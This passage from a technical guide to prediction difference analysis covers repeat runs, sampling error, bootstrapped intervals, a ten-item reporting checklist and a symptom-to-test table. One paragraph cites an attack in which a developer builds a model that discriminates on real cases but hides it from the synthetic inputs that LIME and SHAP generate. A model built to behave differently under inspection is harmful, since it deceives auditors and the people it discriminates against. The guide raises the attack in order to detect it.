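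A simpler test suits prediction differences well because it doesn't depend on rankings. The analyst removes several attributes at once and compares the actual change in the output with the sum of their individual scores. The gap is the error someone would make by adding up the scores to predict the change. The average squared gap over many such removals is a version of what Sarpong and Commey call *infidelity*. When both values in 1 OR 1 are removed, the gap is their joint effect, 0.25.

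### Repeating the calculation

Before comparing methods, an analyst should check whether one method gives similar scores when repeated. The first repeat uses new random draws and keeps everything else the same. Suppose two attributes have true scores of 0.30 and 0.26, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the worst case for 100 draws. If each attribute is scored with separate draws, about 29% of runs will put them in the wrong order. This falls to 13% with 400 draws and about 1% with 1,600. If the order doesn't matter much, it is easier to report a tie.

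Bootstrapped intervals show this without a full repeat. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh resamples his background cases 300 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. He also measures confidence in the most common label, such as "gated", by the share of the 300 samples that produced it.

Resampling can't account for replacement values that weren't drawn originally. If 100 draws all give the same output, every resample will too, and the interval will have zero width, even if a rare replacement value would have changed the prediction.

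The next check is to repeat the analysis with a different replacement distribution. As in Oh's comparison of samplers, the rankings can differ without either being wrong, but an analyst whose conclusion holds under only one distribution should say so. The comparison can also expose deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer builds a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Independent averaging generates similar inputs, so the same attack could work against it, and taking more draws would only reproduce the false result.

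For images and text, the analyst can also repeat the analysis with different groupings, by shifting the grid of patches, using a larger patch, or removing sentences instead of words. If two regions each score zero separately but score highly when treated as one region, they probably substitute for each other.

Blücher and colleagues' 2024 results suggest first repeating the analysis with a different replacement for the removed regions. They removed regions in random order and recorded the average probability that the network still gave to the original class. The choice of replacement typically changed this probability by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of regions, 0.06 for the network and 0.04 for the shape of the regions.

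Stability alone is weak evidence that scores can be trusted, since a program that always returned zero would be perfectly stable. Disagreement between two methods also needs careful interpretation. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same grouping, then that they use the same replacement distribution, and then how large the sampling error is. A disagreement counts as real only if it remains after all three checks.

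### What a published score should state

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such scores. They offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Applied to prediction difference analysis, it asks for the following:

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Model and output | the model, its training data, the class, and whether the score uses probabilities, log odds or raw scores |
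| 2. Attributes | columns, patches, words or sentences, and any smoothing or clipping of the map |
| 3. Reference | which cases supply the replacement values, and how many |
| 4. Meaning of removal | independent averaging, conditional averaging or a single filler |
| 5. Sampling design | which attributes or sets the analyst removed, and how the draws were made |
| 6. Guarantees | an ignored attribute scores zero, but the scores need not add up to the total change |
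| 7. Approximation | number of draws, random seed and an interval for each score |
| 8. Randomisation check | whether the scores change with random weights or shuffled labels |
| 9. Quality measures | one test of faithfulness, such as deletion, and one of stability |
| 10. Known failures | correlated attributes, substitutes or saturation, where they are likely |

The statement can be short. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples, for a credit model with 14 attributes, covers all ten items in one paragraph, including a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

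It would help to report the total change alongside the prediction differences. This is the prediction minus the average prediction with every attribute removed, and it takes only one more average to compute. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a row of zeros means there was nothing to explain.

### From a symptom to the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scores are near zero, but the total change is large | substitution or saturation | recompute in log odds, then remove suspected substitutes together or estimate Shapley values |
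| All scores are near zero, but only with conditional averaging | the attributes predict one another | repeat with independent averaging and check the altered inputs |
| The scores add up to far more than the total change | joint necessity, so the scores count the same joint effect several times | measure the joint effects of the highest-scoring attributes |
| The ranking changes between runs with the same settings | too few draws, or nearly equal scores | increase the draws and report intervals, with ties where the order stays uncertain |
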